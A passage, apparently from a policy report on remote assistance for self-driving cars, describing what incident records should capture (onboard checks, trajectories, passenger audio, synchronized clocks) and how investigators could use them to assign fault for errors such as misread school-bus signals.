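| The onboard check | The evidence it used, its result and any change to the plan | Whether the ADS had grounds to reject the answer |
| The movement | The planned trajectory and what the car actually did | Whether the car followed the plan |

When a passenger gives the guidance, the record should include the original audio as well as the transcript. If the software misheard the passenger, anyone relying on the transcript alone would wrongly blame the passenger. Companies may have to tell passengers about these recordings, since California requires them to disclose what personal information they collect.

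All the entries also need a common clock. Suppose an assistant says the road is clear at 10.0 seconds by the assistant's clock, and a child steps out at 10.4 seconds by the car's clock. If the assistant's clock runs half a second behind the car's, the answer came at 10.5 seconds by the car's clock, after the child had stepped out.

An investigator could use these records to distinguish mistakes that look identical from outside. If an assistant wrongly says that a school bus's signals are inactive, even though the image was sharp and the question clear, the fault probably lies with the assistant or the training. If there was glare across the lights, the fault probably lies with the camera or the display, and if the question combined two facts, it probably lies with whoever designed the question. The onboard check's record could also show that the car still estimated a substantial chance that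 the signals were active but drove on anyway, in which case the company had set the limit for proceeding too high.
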